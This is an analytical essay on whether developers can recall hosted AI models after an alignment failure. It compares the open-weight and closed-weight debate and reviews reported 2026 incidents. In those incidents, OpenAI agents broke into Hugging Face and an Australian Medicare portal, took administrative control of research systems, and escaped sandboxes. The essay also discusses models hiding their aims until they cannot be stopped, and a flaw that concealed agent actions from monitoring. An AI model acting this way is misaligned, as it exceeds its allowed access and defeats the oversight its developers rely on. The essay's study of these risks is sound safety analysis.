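*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) divides the future into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would succeed at either if it tried. The book argues that developers can learn from failures at *alignment* (giving an AI aims that are safe for people) Before, but nobody would survive a failure After to learn from it. The methods they develop Before therefore have to work the first time they are used on a superintelligence.

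Developers can't test their alignment methods in the conditions that matter most, when they can no longer switch the model off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still throw Bob out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A hosted model that its developer can switch off is in much the same position as Bob in the town.

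Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the critical try at the first moment when AI could disempower all humans if it tried. He points out that having only one try is alarming only if there is also reason to think that alignment could well fail. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has one try at not being poisoned, but poison is very unlikely.

Hosted access offers some hope of escaping this. If a dangerous model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer could switch it off after a failure, repair it and try again. For that to work, five things must be true:

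1. Somebody notices the failure in time.
2. Every dangerous copy is in reach.
3. The people in charge choose to act.
4. The harm stops when the model does.
5. The people in charge are still able to act.

If each of the five conditions has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones above it are, the recall succeeds 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, that falls to 33 percent. If any one condition is certain to fail, the recall fails, however likely the others are.

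### Noticing the failure in time

A host can log every request, so it has a better chance of spotting trouble than a developer that has published its weights. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the logs would be enough. Its example is a pandemic that somebody started with a hosted model's help. The developer may have kept only the conversations that its safeguards flagged as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may not have flagged the conversation either. The attacker could have split the work across several accounts and models. The developer might also prefer to hide what it found.

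Hosts catch some misuse. According to the same post, in 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign that used its coding tool. But nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed, so this case can't show how often hosts detect misuse.

Dates are available for two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outsiders' systems during OpenAI's own training or tests. OpenAI had custody of the models and didn't need anyone's permission to stop them.

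From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected, according to its incident report. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate its agents. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same attack.

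The other incident began earlier but took longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

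| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of its agents' part | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Time to discovery | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| What followed | Most of the models shut down by 23 July, the last on 29 July | Government told on 10 September |
| Time from discovery to that step | 3 to 9 days | At least 29 days |

Detection took nine of the twelve days up to 23 July in the first case, and about two-thirds of the 84 days in the second. The response was quicker, as OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, not much longer than Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so even an instant shutdown could only have prevented another attack.

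OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the Medicare breach without the July attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays the company's account that what had happened at Hugging Face led it to review old training and test runs, and that it found the breach during that review. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

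Most of the July dates come from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the slow week that followed.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI would notice a similar fault sooner in a public model. But developers try out their most capable models internally first, so detection needs to work there too.

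### Seeing a warning and deciding to act

The nine-day figure also depends on when the fault began. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Another alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some fixes, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

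OpenAI could have stopped the tests during the two weeks between 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face. People had noticed something wrong but hadn't recognised how serious it was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now plans to set severity levels at which staff must escalate a problem, and to specify who may pause or end a test.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of response. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their book, they write that AI systems have already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that people have mostly shrugged. Each case was easy to dismiss because it was rare or the test was contrived. The next attempt then seems familiar, even if it is a little more competent. The developer's commercial interest in keeping a model running adds to the problem.

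Governments have sometimes acted on warnings. In June 2026 the American government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The Medicare breach led to an Australian government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. A recall also requires much less of people than the halt to frontier AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want from governments, because one company can recall a model by itself, even if the public shrugs at the warning.

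To make good use of a second attempt, the developer also has to understand why the first one failed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Apollo 1, whose cabin caught fire during a rehearsal in 1967, killing the crew. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

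GPT-4o falls between these cases, since OpenAI identified a probable cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares observe that flattery was still a problem in AI models months later, in August 2025. A developer that recalls a model and replaces it with a version that has a milder form of the same fault has had a second attempt without learning much from the first.

### Copies, lasting harm and loss of control

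A developer can't recall copies that thieves or customers hold on their own machines, and it can also lose track of copies on its own machines. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down the family of models behind the July attack. Six days later it found another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) still in use and shut that down as well.

The harm from a copy that a recall misses depends on the model's fault. A leftover copy of a flattering chatbot would affect only the people using it, while a single copy of a model that can design a pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A developer could lower this risk by keeping a new model on a few of its own servers until it has a long safety record, though that means turning away customers who want it on other servers.

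Switching off every copy may still not end the harm. Someone who already has a pathogen's design no longer needs the model. In OpenAI's case, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of the company's research systems. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this. A recall works better against harm that depends on continued use, such as bad medical advice, because no more patients receive it.

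The events of 19 July also bear on whether people will still be able to act. OpenAI's agents had taken some administrative control of its machines. Staff regained it and removed the administrator accounts the agents had created. This is encouraging, but by the company's account the agents were only trying to solve the tests it had set them, and staff did not face a system that was trying to stop them from shutting it down.

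### Three failures compared

The table applies the five conditions to a hosted-only model that nobody has stolen, in three kinds of failure.

| | A customer misuses the model | The model has a visible flaw | A capable system behaves well until nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time? | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Every copy in reach? | Yes | Yes | Only until it copies itself elsewhere |
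| People choose to act? | Probably, if the harm is clear | Usually, after some delay | They see no reason to until too late |
| Harm stops with the model? | Not if the attacker has what they need | Mostly | No |
| People still able to act? | Yes | Yes | No |

Recall works best when the flaw is visible, as GPT-4o's flattery was. Recalling the model gave OpenAI a second attempt, but it did not undo any impulsive decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

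If someone misuses a model, recalling it gives society a second chance to stop the next attacker, but perhaps not the first. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that if AI helped start a pandemic, people might respond by building more AI to defend against the next one.

Recall fails against a capable system that hides its aims, because the developer has no reason to use the off switch while the switch still works. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don’t give warning shots." They think an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. The failures people do see would come from weaker systems, whose danger need not be proportional to their capability. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

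Even so, another supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, finds some use for kill switches in chips and procedures for shutting down data centres. It says these clearly don't solve the problem alone, since there may be no warning and people may not respond well to one. But it calls them a relatively cheap step that could help in marginal cases.

### Whether smaller failures teach enough

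In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. But he thinks people can still learn something from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of sometimes conflating the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn beforehand. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* replies that Yudkowsky never claimed people would learn nothing, and reads him as asking whether they will learn enough.

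Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, addressed this question in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and the discussion below it. He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with more work. In the book's example, this would mean many Bobs, some of whom would run real towns and provinces before anyone offered one control of a country. If models were developing a tendency to secretly pursue their own aims, Barak thinks it would change gradually between generations, and people would see increasingly large failures. He finds it very unlikely that a model that still fails at ordinary tasks would hide its intentions perfectly.

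Barak acknowledges that people might explain the failures away, but writes that humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all." If he is right that there will be many shots, the ability to recall models is very valuable, because developers can stop each failing model and study it before building the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters in the discussion reply that a gradual approach still ends in a new situation. A model that could not win a fight with its developers has good reason to behave, whatever it wants, but that reason disappears once it could win. Developers may improve their monitoring after each failure, but they can't learn whether it catches a model able to take over until such a model exists, and if it failed then, they couldn't try again. Another participant answers that a difference in conditions need not matter, since a machine built in America usually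 works in Australia. But this analogy leaves out the change in incentives, because moving a machine to Australia doesn't give it a new reason to misbehave.

One of the supporters also grants that a model might try to take over with only a 10 percent chance of success if it expected more powerful models to replace it. If the attempt failed, people would have a clear warning while they could still switch the model off. The prospect of recall could therefore lead a model to try early, or lead a more patient one to hide better.

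The incidents of 2026 offer some support to each side. OpenAI's agents broke small rules in the spring and attacked another company in July, which fits Barak's prediction that failures will be visible and will grow. On 27 June, staff decided that the test could continue, which fits both Barak's worry about people explaining failures away and Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about people shrugging them off. The two sides disagree most about AIs that wait to act until nobody can stop them. OpenAI's agents do not seem to have been doing that, so the incidents are little evidence either way on that question.

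Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. But people may need other AIs to restrain a powerful one, and those could take over if they acted together. A developer's power to recall its own models would not cover its competitors' models. Several AI systems could also cause a disaster without coordinating, if each seized some power at about the same time. Carlsmith notes that people have a better chance of dealing with one such system before the next acts if the two act six months apart rather than days apart. OpenAI took nine days to trace one set of attacks to its own agents and up to 55 days to find another, so if two such systems had acted only days apart, it might still have been unaware of the first when the second acted.

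## Whether developer custody buys time for safety or mainly commercial advantage

*Safety time* is the period in which a dangerous ability exists only in models that somebody can recall. It starts when a hosted model first has the ability and ends when someone steals the weights, or distils or trains an equally dangerous model that nobody can recall.

During the same period, anyone who wants the ability has to buy it from a company that hosts it. A developer that cares only about profit would therefore guard its weights just as closely as one that cares about safety. The two differ in how they use the time, which improves safety only if someone uses it to make repairs, do research or prepare defences.

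### How much work fits into four months

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or 120 days. If the developer needs 30 days to recognise that its new model is dangerous, it has 90 days left before open-weight models catch up. That is enough time for a repair like the one to Fable 5, which Anthropic returned to service 18 days after the government's order, but not for a research problem that takes two years to solve.

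The Fable 5 repair was a classifier on Anthropic's servers, so it won't restrain an open-weight model that later acquires the same ability. Helping defenders prepare has a longer-lasting benefit. By Anthropic's account, some defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before an open-weight model had similar hacking capabilities. An attacker with the open model can't exploit the flaws those defenders fixed in that time.

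Defenders may have much less time to prepare for biological threats. Dario Amodei worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

Successive leads don't add up to a longer one. Suppose a safety problem takes two years to solve. During that time, a developer releases a more dangerous model every four months, and open models match each one four months later. When the problem is solved, open models already have five of the six dangerous abilities, which nobody can recall, and are about to gain the sixth. The developer could pause to give the research more time, but its competitors would catch up within four months.

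### The case for keeping the weights

Shevlane defends structured access largely as a way to gain time for safety work. He hopes researchers can use that time to learn a model's abilities and flaws before its spread becomes irreversible. He also acknowledges that companies may keep models private to stay ahead of competitors, and warns that if outsiders can't study a model at all, nobody will understand it well enough to make it safe.

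*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people find and fix its bugs, but that publishing AI models is likely to favour attackers as the models become more capable. Attackers can strip out a published model's safeguards or train it further for harmful work, whereas safety researchers need a lot of time and money to find flaws and often have no simple fix.

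They limit their conclusion to some highly capable models, which they think developers should not publish "at least initially". Publication may become safe later if society is better prepared. They propose testing this with a staged release like GPT-2's, but through an API. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would probably lead to misuse. But a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless regulation makes the whole industry wait.

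Hosting makes outside scrutiny harder, and Seger and colleagues suggest audits, special access for researchers and rewards for reporting faults. OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits for reports of faults in ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. Audits are less reliable when developers choose their own auditors, because they can choose friendly ones.

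### The case for publishing them

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model's *marginal risk* as the danger it adds to what people can already do with web searches, existing software and closed models. To measure it, a study has to identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show how much risk the open model adds, how easily people could defend against it, and what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the gaps don't make those six studies wrong, but the studies are insufficient to show an increased risk.

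They then tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread.

The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and should be reassessed, because open-weight models have since become far better at hacking. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

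The marginal risk of publishing a model and the time for safety work gained by keeping it hosted both depend on the gap between its abilities and those of models anyone can already download. If a downloadable model is just as good at designing malware, publishing another adds little risk, and keeping the new one hosted gains no time. Both the risk and the time gained are large when only one hosted model has the ability. People on both sides of the dispute could therefore agree about many particular models if someone measured the gap.

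They would still disagree about power. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, even when millions of people depend on the model. Many products that rely on one model can also all fail together. When a developer retires a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it. The marginal-risk method, however, leaves out unforeseen dangers and AI takeover, which worry many supporters of custody most.

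The dispute intensified in July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that closed models can be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

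Many of the signatories have a commercial interest too. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines. OpenAI also signed, although two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Anthropic did not sign the letter and published a reply three days later, as Willison (2026) noted. In the reply, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic ever advocated banning open weights. He writes that a ban on American companies using such models would protect American developers from competition, "but that has never been my goal." He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's assumption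 that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle the question.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Axios adds that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. That gives Anthropic a commercial motive for raising its concern about viruses, but it doesn't show that the concern is insincere or mistaken.

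In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) offers a test that people on both sides could use. Buytaert founded the open-source website software Drupal and supports open weights. He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, though he thought one would come. Whether blocking a release would reduce the danger depends on how much safety time it provides. If a foreign company is likely to publish an equal model in four months, the government gains four months at most and needs a plan for using them.

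### Training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI used some of its lead for safety work in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety.

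In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

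Those 11 days are about 9 percent of a four-month lead. OpenAI clearly gained something from them, but outsiders can't yet confirm how much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

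In September, Reuters also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. The company presumably lost sales as a result. But neither this decision nor the training pauses took away a model that customers were already using, and a company that publishes its weights can also stop training or hold back a new model. OpenAI's decisions are good evidence that it will sometimes accept delay for safety, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw a popular product.

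### Cutting off customers for business reasons

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf made a coding tool that competed with Anthropic's own, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company for $3 billion. Windsurf said it got less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason and also mentioned limited computing power, neither of which concerned the safety of the models. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

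OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, another coding tool, is harder to classify. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November and would not provide future ones. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accuses Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and writes that Elon Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cites a new level of accountability for how customers use Astra, which is at least partly a safety reason.

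Others saw OpenAI's decision as commercial. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that it turned access to models into a way to compete and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. SpaceX's AI business was also a rival, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 model was already available in Cursor. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. That is easier to explain if OpenAI was worried about SpaceX as a business partner than if it thought the models were dangerous in a coding tool.

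OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access past the deadline, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that also opened Astra to more of the tool's users. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses the tool's new name, reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. If those protections are substantial, OpenAI may have got the assurance it wanted. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't described them in detail or explained its change of mind. The article relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell it data-centre capacity.

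Only a week after Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic also restricted it for business reasons. Subscribers were to lose access on 8 July unless they bought usage credits, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An Anthropic engineer said the company would restore the model to standard plans when capacity allowed. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July after a backlash. Capacity is a believable reason, since frontier models are expensive to run, but charging more also brings in more money from the same machines.

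| Decision | Notice | Company's reason | Motive suggested by others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Under a week | Reported sale to OpenAI; limited computing power | Blocking a competitor | Most direct access ended |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | Distrust of SpaceX; accountability for Astra | Helping Codex | Reversed |
| Fable 5 for subscribers, 2026 | At most weeks | Limited capacity | None reported | Extended by days after complaints |

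None of this proves that safety is a pretext, since a company can use the same controls to stop both attackers and competitors. But customers who have seen developers use these controls for commercial advantage have good reason to ask for evidence when a developer cites safety.

### What a recall costs the developer

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day. Withdrawing it for 18 days costs $180 million in revenue if customers buy nothing else from the developer. Losing 5 percent of them for good costs another $183 million over the following year. The developer bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit of preventing a cyberattack goes to people who are not its customers.

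When a developer withdraws a model, competitors gain the customers who leave. If a competitor's model is less safe, the withdrawal may increase the total danger, and a developer can always use this argument against acting. Lawsuits, government orders and lost trust give developers reasons to withdraw a faulty model. These pressures are strongest when the fault annoys paying customers, as GPT-4o's flattery did. The developer has less commercial reason to act on a fault that mainly endangers people who aren't its customers.

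Anthropic's safety policy changed to reflect this competition. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The condition makes some sense, because a developer without a lead gains no time for safety by pausing. Others reach the same ability anyway, and the developer loses money and influence it might have used for safety.

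But this reasoning could keep every leading company from pausing. If three developers are equally advanced, each can cite the other two as a reason not to pause, and each judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The headline of Transformer's report, "The end of voluntary pauses", was too sweeping, because OpenAI paused training twice later that year, though only after its own agents had caused trouble. Rules that bind every developer would weaken the excuse, and Anthropic does support mandatory testing.

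### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The strongest evidence that custody serves safety would be a developer voluntarily withdrawing a profitable model, at a high cost, because it endangered people who are not its customers. Neither of the best-known recalls fits this description. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order that it opposed. OpenAI voluntarily rolled back GPT-4o because it flattered users, and Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and can't be recalled. But customers disliked GPT-4o's flattery and OpenAI had an older version ready, so a company interested only in profit might have done the same.

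Developers could also publish in advance the conditions under which they would recall a model. A useful commitment would specify a measurable event, an action and a deadline. For example, a developer could commit to restricting a model within six hours of confirming that strangers can use it to break into power grids. Outsiders could then check whether the developer kept its word when doing so was expensive. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies does not yet include commitments this specific.

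Rehearsals would show whether a developer had prepared to recall a model. The developer could switch off a model at a quiet hour, move essential customers to an older one, and publish how long it took to stop every copy, including those on partners' clouds. OpenAI's exercise in September tested whether agents could get out of its research systems. That is valuable, but it doesn't show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a product used by millions.

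Whether a developer releases its older models is also evidence of why it keeps weights private. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding the old one no longer gains time for safety. A developer that cared only about safety would then have little reason to keep the weights private, unless they revealed how to build something more dangerous. Several commercial reasons would remain, such as continuing to charge for access.

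The strongest commitment a developer could make would be to let someone else order a recall, such as the kind of neutral third party that Shevlane suggests for setting the rules of access. METR and Redwood can examine OpenAI's systems and publish what they find, but they have no known power to stop a model. Governments already have some power to order or request a recall, but they have their own commercial and military interests. A neutral body would need a published standard of proof and a contract that required the developer and its cloud partners to carry out any recall it ordered.
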